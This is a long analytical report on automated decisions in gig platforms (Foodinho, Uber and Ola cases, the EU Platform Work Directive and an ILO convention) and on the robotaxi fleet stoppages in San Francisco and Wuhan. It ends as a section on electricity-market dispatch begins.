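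A second investigation followed the death of Sebastian Galassi, a rider who had a fatal road accident in Florence on 1 October 2022 while making a Glovo delivery. Foodinho's system sent him an automatic message about the deactivation of his account. The Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) records the company's explanation that an employee had closed the account by hand so that nobody else could use it, and that the message went out by mistake. The company said it had entered "other" as the reason because the software required one and death was not on the list.

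The inspectors also learned how Foodinho calculated its "excellence score", which affected how early riders could book slots. The score covered the last 28 days of a rider's activity and gave recent days more weight. In Florence, the number of orders delivered counted for 45% of the score, customer ratings for 33%, work in high-demand slots for 17% and missed bookings for 5%.

The high-demand slots were usually at dinner time on Saturday and Sunday. A Florence rider who never worked those hours but had full marks for everything else would get $0.83 \times 5 = 4.15$ out of 5. The software then stretched the scores so that the lowest in the city became 0 and the highest became 5. If the original scores ran from 4 to 5, a range the company gave as an example, 4.15 would become 0.75. A rider slightly below the others would get a very low score, and could not check it without knowing everyone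 else's scores.

In 2022 Foodinho deactivated 6,369 accounts in Italy and blocked 53,861. Only 36,545 couriers delivered at least one order that year, so the number of blocks probably includes repeat blocks or dormant accounts. Some blocks were routine, such as for expired documents or for customers' cash that a courier had not yet paid in. The system sent the blocking message automatically, and staff looked at whatever the courier sent back.

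The Garante, Italy's privacy authority, fined Foodinho €5 million in November 2024. Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines, lists the GDPR's right to human intervention among the provisions the company broke. The company also had to prevent discriminatory uses of customer feedback and follow Italy's limits on remote monitoring, according to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024).

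### Uber and Ola in the Netherlands

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers for Uber and the Indian ride-hailing company Ola. Uber had dismissed some of them for alleged fraud after its software flagged their accounts. Uber said staff had reviewed the cases, but the court considered their role little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what the reviewers were qualified to judge, and the reviewers had not heard from the drivers. The court ordered Uber to explain the dismissals and how it used drivers' data to match trips and set pay. It ordered Ola to disclose drivers' fraud scores and earnings profiles.

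The Dutch fine against Uber in August 2026 concerned similar decisions between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, worked on it. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber deactivated accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings.

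Uber disputes part of this. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also called the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number excludes temporary suspensions, which were also part of the case. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The decision is still under appeal, so a driver who lost an account in 2018 has waited eight years for a final outcome.

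### What the directive requires

Much of the argument with Uber is about the GDPR's word "solely", because a company can avoid the rule by showing that a person took part in the decision. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, is broader. It covers systems that "take or support" decisions that significantly affect a worker, including those about access to work, pay for a single job and account closures. Its rules on data and algorithms protect self-employed people as well as employees.

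Article 7 bans platforms' automated systems from processing data about workers' emotions or private conversations, and from collecting data while people are neither working nor offering to work. The systems may not infer a worker's health, religion or union membership, or predict whether workers will exercise rights such as collective action. The article also forbids identifying workers by comparing their biometric data with records in a database. It may still allow a check that compares a selfie only with the same rider's earlier photograph, as Foodinho's did until July 2022.

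These bans would not have changed Deliveroo's score, which penalised absence without predicting strikes. A platform can excuse an ill rider only if it knows about the illness. Its software is not allowed to infer this, so riders need a way to tell the platform themselves.

Under Article 9, platforms must disclose the main factors in automated decisions, how much each counts and how workers' behaviour affects the result. They must also state the grounds for suspending an account. Workers get a short version by their first day, before any change that affects their working conditions and whenever they ask. Their representatives get the full details before a system comes into use. Riders in Florence would therefore learn the four weights in their score.

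The article does not mention the objective, though. An Uber driver could learn that pay offers depend partly on how likely drivers are to cancel, without learning whether the software's objective is to complete more trips or earn Uber more money.

Article 10 requires platforms to evaluate at least every two years how individual automated decisions affect workers, with the workers' representatives taking part. The staff responsible must have the training and authority to override the software, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. If they find a high risk of discrimination or violations of workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent more such decisions, and may have to change the system or stop using it. Under Article 10, only a human may restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or take any other decision of "equivalent detriment".

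It is unclear how much that last phrase covers. Deliveroo never suspended riders for a low score, but it made low-scoring riders book shifts six hours after the others. In *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, Wang (2026) describes freelancers who gradually stop receiving invitations and asks whether they will see harmful ranking decisions clearly enough to challenge them. Workers can ask for an explanation of any automated decision, but they first have to suspect that a decision was made.

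Article 12 requires platforms to assess whether their systems could cause accidents, strain or psychological harm, and bars them from using those systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on workers. A delivery deadline that riders could meet only by running red lights would be an obvious breach. But Article 12 protects only employees, so it doesn't cover a self-employed courier with the same deadline.

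This makes employment status important for safety as well as pay. Under Article 5, if the facts show that a platform directs and controls a person's work, national law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The European Commission estimates that one in five platform workers has the wrong status (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*).

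### Three weeks without an account

Suppose a self-employed courier called Elena works in a country that has put the directive into law. The platform's software flags her for fraud because several customers said their meals never arrived.

| Day | What happens | Article |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An employee looks at the flag and decides to suspend the account | 10 |
| 0 | The platform sends Elena its reasons in writing | 11 |
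| 1 | She discusses the case with a contact person who has the authority to deal with it | 11 |
| 5 | She asks for a review, or a representative asks for her if national law allows it | 11 |
| 14 | Deadline for correcting the decision if it infringed her rights | 11 |
| 19 | Deadline for answering her request | 11 |

The platform has two weeks from the original decision to correct it, but two weeks from Elena's request to reply, so it could reply on time and still be five days late restoring her account. These articles also do not require the platform to let her work while she waits. If it can't undo the decision, it has to offer compensation.

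In 2022, when Foodinho suspected a courier of fraud, it emailed the courier and suspended the account while it waited up to six days for a reply. The operations team then read the reply and decided whether to deactivate the account permanently. Under Article 10, a person would have to decide on the temporary suspension too.

If Elena goes to court, the judge can order the platform to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the customers' complaints and her location records. Data-protection authorities enforce the articles on algorithms and can impose fines up to the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

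### Four countries on time

A directive takes effect through national laws, which were due by 2 December 2026. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports, from a survey by the news site EUobserver, that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch counted eight countries that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark.

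The countries also differ in what they have chosen to regulate. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers an employment status. The Czech draft combines a presumption of employment with a duty to register with the labour inspectorate, and its main provisions should apply from January 2027 (Szabová, 2026, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*). Even countries that copy the directive closely may disagree about who is an employee, because the directive leaves the test for direction and control to national law and practice.

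Germany's debate is about subcontractors. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, has suggested making food-delivery platforms employ their couriers directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher support the idea in *Employees without Employers* (2026). The directive requires equal protection for people who work through an intermediary, but a courier who deals with a subcontractor may still struggle to find out who suspended their account and who can restore it. The German government was considering a direct-employment rule in May but did not plan to extend the law beyond platform work, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). Ordinary warehouse workers would not get the new rights even if similar software set their pace.

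Couriers in countries that missed the deadline generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company and have to rely on the GDPR and existing labour law. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for missing such deadlines, and in 2025 it ordered Germany to pay €34 million over a directive on whistleblowers. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions also worry that some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws. The directive does not allow countries to use it as a reason for reducing existing protection. China's unions negotiated new rules with 18 large platforms, but those agreements depend on the companies' cooperation in a way that a European law would not.

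### A weaker global standard

On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted its first treaty on platform work, the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026). The treaty requires platforms to tell workers in advance about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about their work. Workers can ask for a written explanation of significant decisions that harm them, and for a review, "as appropriate", if a platform withholds pay or suspends their account.

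The convention calls for "appropriate human involvement" but does not define it. Unlike the EU directive, it does not require a person to decide before an account is deactivated, and it sets no deadline beyond avoiding "unreasonable delay". Governments can also exclude limited categories of platforms and workers.

The convention's safety protections cover more people than the directive's do. Workers of any employment status may leave a situation they reasonably believe is an imminent and serious danger, without undue consequences. In Human Rights Watch's research in a dozen countries, drivers said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing might lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. The convention will come into force a year after two countries ratify it, and will bind only the countries that do.

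### Will the reviewer overrule the software?

These protections assume that a reviewer can tell when the software is wrong and is willing to say so. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded from research on such oversight that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. They tend to defer to bad recommendations and do not reliably improve on good ones. Green warned that requiring human oversight can make a faulty system seem acceptable without fixing it.

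A 2020 field study by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova is more encouraging. Staff at a US child-welfare hotline used a risk score that was sometimes wrong because of a technical fault. They were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had other information about each family, which may have helped them notice wrong scores. A reviewer who sees only a fraud flag and the data behind it has much less information, which is one reason to hear from the courier before deciding.

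Nearly a third of the platform workers in Human Rights Watch's survey in Texas said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said they were later cleared. Roughly one in seven of all the workers surveyed therefore reported being deactivated and later cleared. Appeals evidently change outcomes, but only after people have lost access to work. The survey relies on workers' own accounts and can't show how many of those who weren't cleared deserved to be deactivated.

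Reviewers can have a high reversal rate without judging cases well. Suppose software flags 1,000 couriers for fraud, and 300 of them are innocent. A careful reviewer makes 220 reversals, clearing 150 innocent couriers and mistakenly clearing 70 guilty ones. A reviewer who clears 22% of cases at random also makes 220 reversals, but on average clears only 66 innocent couriers and 154 guilty ones. A platform could distinguish careful from random reviewing by giving a sample of cases to a second reviewer who does not know what the software or the first reviewer concluded. The directive's evaluations, held every two years, would be a good time to run this test, but the directive does not require it.

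The directive also sets looser requirements for the first decision than for later checks. The staff who oversee the system and the contact person who explains decisions must have training and authority, but the person who suspends an account need only be "a human being". The directive doesn't specify how long that person must spend on a case or what evidence they must see, and it doesn't require somebody else to handle the review. National laws could add these conditions.

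When people review automated decisions, their incentives matter as much as their skill. Some Amazon warehouse managers overrode the company's staffing software because they wanted to keep extra people. A fraud reviewer has little reason to overrule the software. If they clear a cheat, the platform loses money and may trace the mistake to them, whereas an innocent courier who loses an account may just move to another platform.

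### Cost, fraud and trade secrets

Platforms object that they have too many workers to review every case by hand. Foodinho told the Garante that the number of riders made automatic messages operationally necessary, but the authority rejected this argument, according to QuotidianoPiù (2024). Foodinho could probably afford human review, judging by its own figures. It carried out 60,230 blocks and deactivations in 2022. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 10,000 hours, or roughly six full-time employees. At an hour each, it would take about 35 employees. Many cases, such as an expired licence, would need very little time.

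A company may hire too few reviewers. One full-time employee handling all 60,230 cases would have less than two minutes for each. Demand for reviews is also uneven. A faulty update that flags thousands of couriers in one evening could overwhelm a team that usually keeps up, just as simultaneous calls from stranded robotaxis have overwhelmed remote staff.

The objection about fraud is stronger. A courier who marks orders as delivered and keeps the food can do it many times in a night, and someone using a borrowed account may be a danger to customers. Software can suspend an account in seconds. The directive has no exception for emergencies, so platforms will need reviewers on duty whenever couriers are working, which is a real expense for a small company. But Uber and Foodinho already had staff who dealt with suspended accounts, and having them review some cases before the suspension instead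 of after it might delay it by only minutes.

Platforms also argue that disclosure helps people cheat. Drivers who know exactly when surge prices begin can create a shortage on purpose, as some did at Reagan National Airport. The directive requires platforms to disclose the main factors, their relative importance and the grounds for suspension, but does not expressly require exact thresholds. A platform could tell drivers that it checks for needless detours without saying how many extra kilometres will trigger a flag. Some gaming will remain possible, but designers can reduce it by choosing measures that workers can improve only by doing the job better.

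On trade secrets, the Amsterdam court held that Uber's and Ola's commercial interests did not justify leaving drivers without an explanation. The directive lets judges order the disclosure of confidential evidence if they consider it relevant and can protect it. The ILO convention is more favourable to companies on this point, since it requires governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. Most of the information a worker needs is not very sensitive. The four weights in Florence would show a rider why their score had fallen, but would be of little use to a competitor building a dispatcher.

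## Robotaxi fleets that stopped together in San Francisco and Wuhan

Robotaxi companies also employ people to check their software's decisions, but a car may have to wait in the road until someone answers. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, sent staff more requests than they could handle and stood at dark traffic lights waiting for replies. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 cars run by Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads in Wuhan.

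Both events were common-mode failures, in which one fault or condition disables many units at once because they share a component or a rule. A human driver who freezes at a dark traffic signal blocks one lane, and the next driver will probably get through, but cars running the same software are likely to freeze for the same reason at the same time.

### The car, the fleet and the people on call

A robotaxi company makes its decisions in three places.

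| Where | Typical decisions | Needs a connection? |
|---|---|---|
| In the car | Steering, braking, when to cross a junction | No |
| Central systems | Which car takes which passenger, when cars return to the depot | Yes |
| Remote assistance | Answers to a car's questions | Yes |

Remote assistants are staff who respond when a driverless vehicle requests help deciding how to proceed. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, Waymo has about 70 of these assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Other staff talk to passengers or answer a hotline for police and firefighters.

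A Waymo can cross a junction by itself when the traffic lights are out. Its software treats the junction as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes, though, the car sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and stays stopped until the reply arrives.

In the industry's classification, a level 4 car can handle its normal driving conditions without a human stepping in. Smith, a law professor, argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car deserves that label only if it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe state while it waits for help. If it just pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, Smith would call it level 3, which depends on a person to take over.

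### The afternoon of 20 December

A fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the company's customers in San Francisco. In January, Waymo (2026) described the day's events to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of the two state agencies that license robotaxis.

| Time | What happened, according to Waymo |
|---|---|
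| 12:00 | Some traffic signals are dark, and the cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own depots have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends the service and tries to park its cars or bring them back |
| Next day | The service resumes, except where the power is still out |

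Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, gave a different account of the early hours, telling a hearing in March that problems with the cars began almost immediately. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that a Waymo blocked firefighters responding to the original substation fire. Since that fire caused the power cut, the obstruction probably happened well before 5 pm, unless the crews were answering a later call to the same site.

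The confirmation rule dated from Waymo's early days in the city. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post Waymo published three days after the blackout, explains that the company adopted the rule out of caution and that it had worked in smaller outages. Waymo had not adapted it to a fleet of hundreds of cars. In terms of the courier example, the rule placed very little weight on the danger of standing still compared with the danger of crossing.

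This looks more like an oversight than a risk that Waymo knowingly accepted. The company gained nothing from stranded cars and began changing the rule within days. But it had plenty of warning. City officials had flagged dozens of reports of robotaxis blocking traffic before California approved the commercial service in August 2023. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had called for emergency plans that accounted for remote assistants being overwhelmed, and in late 2024 a federal advisory committee recommended planning for emergencies.

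Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once, and said the company should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble started. The distinction between software and operations is useful but slightly too sharp, because the rule that made the cars request help was part of the software.

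Waymo's managers waited because their protocol was to get passengers to their destinations before pausing anything, and because PG&E's estimates of when the power would return were too optimistic. Both reasons make sense for a short outage, but by 5 pm the signals had been dark for five hours. The managers also had no automatic alert for a surge in questions about dark signals. Operators in power control rooms have also lost track of a fast-changing system during blackouts.

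### 7,000 crossings and 1,593 stops

Waymo said in a blog post that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The figure shows that the software could usually deal with them, but not how long the cars took. A car that blocked a junction for 20 minutes before crossing could still count as a success.

Until 2024, CPUC rules did not require companies to give details of cars that had stopped when they should have been moving. That year the CPUC introduced the better measure, which counts every stop of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos spent some time in the area without power and made 1,593 such stops, almost two per car. Together the stops lasted at least 53 hours.

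More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the rest, which SFCTA puts at 63 or more. Waymo points out that not every stop happened at a dark signal and that some of the cars it retrieved were parked out of the way. It also says that routine traffic and other people's erratic driving caused some of the stops. These are fair objections to treating the number as a count of blocked junctions. Waymo could settle the matter by publishing how long each car stood in a traffic lane, but its representatives declined to tell the city how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

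Waymo was also slow to disclose how many times its cars had stopped. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes a CPUC conference on 9 January at which the company acknowledged only a "small number of instances" of cars obstructing emergency vehicles. A judge reprimanded Waymo for treating the number of stops as a trade secret, and the company disclosed it three weeks later.

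Some of the worst harm involved only a few cars. SFCTA counts at least three that directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked crews on their way to two fires. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor reached an executive at once through his own contacts, which an ordinary fire crew doesn't have.

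In its January filing, Waymo said the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the CPUC's new rules to address. At the March hearing, Waymo's Sam Cooper conceded that the company "did not perform well", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

None of this shows how much of the city's gridlock Waymo caused. With so many signals out, the streets would have jammed anyway, and police were directing traffic by hand. Waymo's cars may also prevent far more harm than they caused that night. The company says its cars in San Francisco have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers. That average is a poor guide to an emergency in which the whole fleet stops, and it counts only crashes, so it would not include a delayed ambulance.

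### Why a safe check can strand a fleet

An example with invented numbers shows how the backlog forms. A company has 800 cars and 30 remote assistants, and each answer takes one minute, so the staff can give 1,800 answers an hour. On a normal day each car asks one question an hour, and the 800 requests keep about 13 assistants busy at any moment. The cars' questions are unrelated, so more than 30 almost never arrive together.

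Then the power fails. Every ten minutes, each car now meets a dark signal and sends a request to confirm it. The cars send 4,800 requests an hour, and the backlog starts to grow by 3,000 an hour.

It can't keep growing at that pace, because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't ask another question. Once the staff are fully busy, the number of cars still driving settles at the number whose questions they can answer:

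$$D = \frac{c\,\mu}{\lambda} = \frac{30 \times 60}{6} = 300.$$

Here $D$ is the number of cars driving, $c$ is the number of assistants, $\mu$ is the number of answers each assistant can give per hour, and $\lambda$ is the number of questions a car sends per hour of driving. The other 500 cars are standing still, and each waits about 17 minutes for a reply. The formula does not include the size of the fleet, so if the company sent out another 200 cars, 300 would still be driving and 700 would be standing still.

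The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time. It gives averages and ignores short queues that arise by chance.

| Situation | Cars driving | Cars stopped | Minutes to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 787 | 13 | 1 |
| Blackout | 300 | 500 | 17 |
| Blackout, and each answer takes two minutes | 150 | 650 | 43 |
| Blackout with 80 assistants | 727 | 73 | 1 |
| Blackout with a fleet of 300 | 273 | 27 | 1 |
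| Blackout, and cars ask a quarter as often | 780 | 20 | 1 |
| Blackout, with urgent questions first | 300 | 500 | 1 if urgent, 18 if not |

The check is sensible for a single car because it takes a minute and may prevent a crash. But when every car requests one at once, the wait grows to 17 minutes, and the line of stopped cars can delay an ambulance. An engineer who tested the rule on one car, or even on 800 cars on an ordinary day, would not find the problem.

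The third row is a simple version of a feedback loop that Smith suspects. Gridlocked junctions are harder to judge from a camera, so answers slow down just when there are more questions, which strands more cars and adds to the gridlock. Smith also noticed in pictures from that evening that some Waymos were blocking others. If three stand in a line, answering the last one doesn't help until the first has moved, and by then the last may need another answer. A system that handles each car separately will waste answers this way.

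#### Priority rules

Answering urgent questions first frees the same number of cars, but it frees the urgent ones sooner. If one question in ten comes from a car blocking an emergency vehicle, those cars get an answer within a minute, and the others wait about 18 minutes instead of 17. This is well worth the extra minute if the software can tell which cars are in the way. In December the fire crews knew which cars were in the way, but they were waiting on hold. Waymo told the hearing in March that it had since created a triage system.

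#### Smaller fleets

Cutting the fleet from 800 cars to 300 would only slightly reduce the service. There would be 273 cars driving instead of 300, and 27 in the way instead of 500. But the company would have to act quickly, because about 320 cars would be standing still after ten minutes of overload, and 475 after half an hour. In San Francisco, about 55 minutes passed between the surge in questions and the suspension. Calling cars home at that stage also means driving them through more dark junctions.

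In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, a Reuters analysis, Koopman and the former US safety adviser Missy Cummings both say that companies should have to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. The example supports them, but the risk depends on the number of cars per available assistant during the worst plausible surge, so a small company with three assistants could fail in the same way. Waymo declined to tell the city its ratio. The ratio can't be worked out from the figure of 70 assistants either, because that figure leaves out how many were on duty and how many other cities they were serving.

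#### A local fallback

Each car could also stop waiting after two minutes without an answer and either pull over or cross under the ordinary four-way-stop rule. No more than about 133 of the 800 cars would then be standing in the road at once, even if the staff answered none of them.

Pulling over is the safer choice where there is room. Crossing without the check adds more risk the more often an assistant would have told the car to stay put. Waymo said in its filing that it can't always tell whether the help was necessary without an expert review of each stop. Reviewing a sample of December's confirmations would show how much safety the check added.

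Waymo's remedy is closest to the row in which cars ask less often. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which tells the cars why the signals are dark and reduces their questions. It has also set up an alert for sudden surges in questions about failed signals. These changes should help in the next power cut. They would help less in an earthquake, when the cars might have to ask about rubble, crowds or closed bridges. If the mobile network also failed, the blackout mark and the assistants' answers might not reach the cars.

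### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Police in Wuhan began receiving calls about stationary Apollo Go cars at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a statement early the next morning, they said the cars had stopped in the middle of the road and could not move, but the passengers had got out safely and nobody was hurt. They gave a system failure as the preliminary explanation and said the investigation was continuing.

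The police statement did not give the number of cars involved. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) takes the figure of at least 100 from a traffic officer in a video published by the Shanghai news outlet The Paper. A later Chinese account, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives a figure of 80 to 100 and reports that several drivers rear-ended stationary cars.

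After about half an hour, an automated voice in one car gave a "network issue" as the cause, and a customer-service agent told another passenger much the same. Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, considered a broken link between the cars and Baidu's central systems more likely than a fault in the driving software. By July, 凤凰网科技 was stating as fact, without naming a source, that the cars had lost contact with the cloud, which triggered a safety rule that required them to stop where they were.

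A lost connection fits what passengers saw and would explain why so many cars stopped together. But a faulty software update or a mistaken command from the centre could look the same to people at the scene. Call-centre staff may also say "network issue" about any fault they don't understand. Caixin Global puts the Wuhan fleet at over 1,000 cars in late 2024, so a complete loss of the cloud might have stopped many more than 100, depending on how many were on the road that evening.

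#### Two hours on the ring road

Lu Guanggu was stuck for nearly two hours on a journey that should have taken about 20 minutes. His car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road, with lorries passing on both sides. The doors opened, but he decided it was safer to stay inside. In a video he gave to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, his calls for help through the car's screen repeatedly disconnect. He rang the company's public number more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). The agent promised to send somebody. After almost an hour, Lu called the police, who arrived at about 11 pm with an Apollo Go driver.

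All this time, the app showed his trip as still in progress. The company later offered him two free rides and two 20-yuan vouchers.

Another passenger told the Chinese outlet Red Star News that an agent answered the emergency button within seconds, offered a refund and let them get out. The help lines therefore worked for some people, which suggests that too many calls, and not only a dead connection, kept Lu waiting. Too many calls had also jammed San Francisco's hotline for first responders.

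The two fleets probably needed different remedies. In San Francisco the cars could reach the assistants, who were too busy. If the reports about Wuhan are right, the cars there could not reach anyone, so more assistants would not have helped. Zhu argued that cars that cannot reach anyone should be able to pull over. Lu told Wang that his car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded. This suggests that the car had somewhere to go and that it could have gone there much earlier, either on its own or directed by somebody at the centre.

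### China's permit freeze

The Chinese authorities reacted more strongly than California's. In April three agencies, including the industry ministry, met officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to review their programmes and improve monitoring. The government also stopped issuing new permits. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, says this stopped companies from adding cars, starting test projects or entering new cities. Apollo Go's service in Wuhan closed altogether.

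Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide said their existing services were running normally. The freeze kept their fleets from growing but did not fix any similar weakness in the cars already on the road. The safety review therefore mattered more than the freeze.

Officials finished the review in late June, and permits began to return city by city. One of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), another Bloomberg report, says that Apollo Go cars had been reappearing in Wuhan since early July, some with safety drivers. By August the public could book them again in three outlying districts, though one user in Caidian waited a long time without getting a car.

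Neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause by late July, although Wuhan's transport bureau had promised in April to publish its findings. In early September, 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not revealed the details of the fault or its repairs. Regulators may have learned what went wrong, but competitors and foreign cities that plan to admit Apollo Go can't check for the same fault unless someone tells them what it was. Baidu began testing in London in July.

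China's most useful response may be a draft national standard completed on 16 June. It would require a car to use its own systems to handle a poor connection or a failure of remote assistance. This would make the local fallback from the worked example a legal duty, and it would cover the failures in both cities. A regulator could test it quite cheaply by disconnecting a car in traffic and watching where it stops.

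### California's rules and their first summer

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles was already drafting them before the blackout, so they are only partly a response to it. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists several measures that bear on stranded fleets:

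- Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds.
- Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and companies must direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes.
- Companies must report when cars become immobilised.
- The department can limit the size of a fleet, or where and in what weather it runs.

The first measure addresses the 53 minutes on hold. The second is weaker than it looks, because its two-minute limit applies only to the company's instruction, and a car that is boxed in or waiting for an assistant can't carry it out. The department's summary mentions qualifications and training for remote staff but no minimum number per car. With the worked example's figures, 30 perfectly trained assistants would still leave 500 cars stopped in the road.

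The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July (Digital Policy Alert, *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*). Three days later, more than 100,000 people came to see San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks, and dozens of Waymos got stuck in the traffic afterwards. Some ran out of battery in the road. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo's staff and the fire department took several hours to clear them.

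The cars had failed together again, this time because they had all spent hours in the same jam. No single car could have predicted this, but the central systems tracked every car's charge and could have kept those with low batteries away from a crowd that the city had been expecting for months. In a letter to the state, the mayor asked for proof that companies can handle large incidents and cited reports that the controls for moving a Waymo by hand had not worked properly, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Smith told the station that keeping robotaxis away from big events could be a short-term answer but not a permanent one, since people such as night cleaners and hospital staff need to get to work or home. Later that month, a member of Congress proposed federal standards to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews,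 as Pho (2026) reported in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*.

In November California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, as KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported. The company then left freeways across the country and recalled its robotaxis for a software update. A shared fault justifies a response on that scale, because any of the cars could make the mistake that one makes at a closed lane. Shared software also lets the company correct every car at once. According to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the update also covers junctions where police direct traffic by hand. Police were doing that all over San Francisco during the blackout in December, so some of the cars may have had this problem then too.

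On 18 November, the day Waymo took its cars off the freeways, heavy rain flooded streets around San Francisco Bay. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports Waymo's statement that it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before pausing the service. Waymo paused the service at around 11 am, after cars had stalled on flooded streets. The record mentions only two of these cars, one that blocked a flooded junction and one that broke down, compared with 1,593 stops in the blackout. The storm and the blackout were very different emergencies, so we can't tell from these numbers how much the smaller fleet helped.

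## Electricity markets: how traders exploited the dispatch program

The program that dispatches power plants gets much of its data from the plants' owners, whereas a robotaxi company's central systems get theirs from the company's own cars. The owners' income depends on what they submit, and some have gamed the program, as drivers at Reagan National Airport gamed Uber's surge prices, but for many millions of dollars.

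In much of the United States, an independent system operator runs both the grid and the market in which power companies sell electricity. CAISO does this in California, MISO in the Midwest, and PJM in several eastern states, including Maryland. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates all three. Its investigations have left a more detailed record than exists for most central controllers, although many ended in settlements in which companies accepted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the law.

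### Least-cost dispatch

Power companies submit offers, which state how much each plant can produce and at what price. The operator then determines who generates what, as Ferris explains in *Markets and Pricing* (2026), and calculates new prices every five minutes from conditions on the grid. Let $c_i$ be the price plant $i$ offers, $p_i$ its output and $D$ the total demand. The program looks for the outputs that

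$$\text{minimise } \sum_i c_i\,p_i$$

$$\text{subject to } \sum_i p_i = D, \qquad 0 \le p_i \le p_i^{\max}, \qquad |f_l| \le F_l \text{ for every line } l.$$

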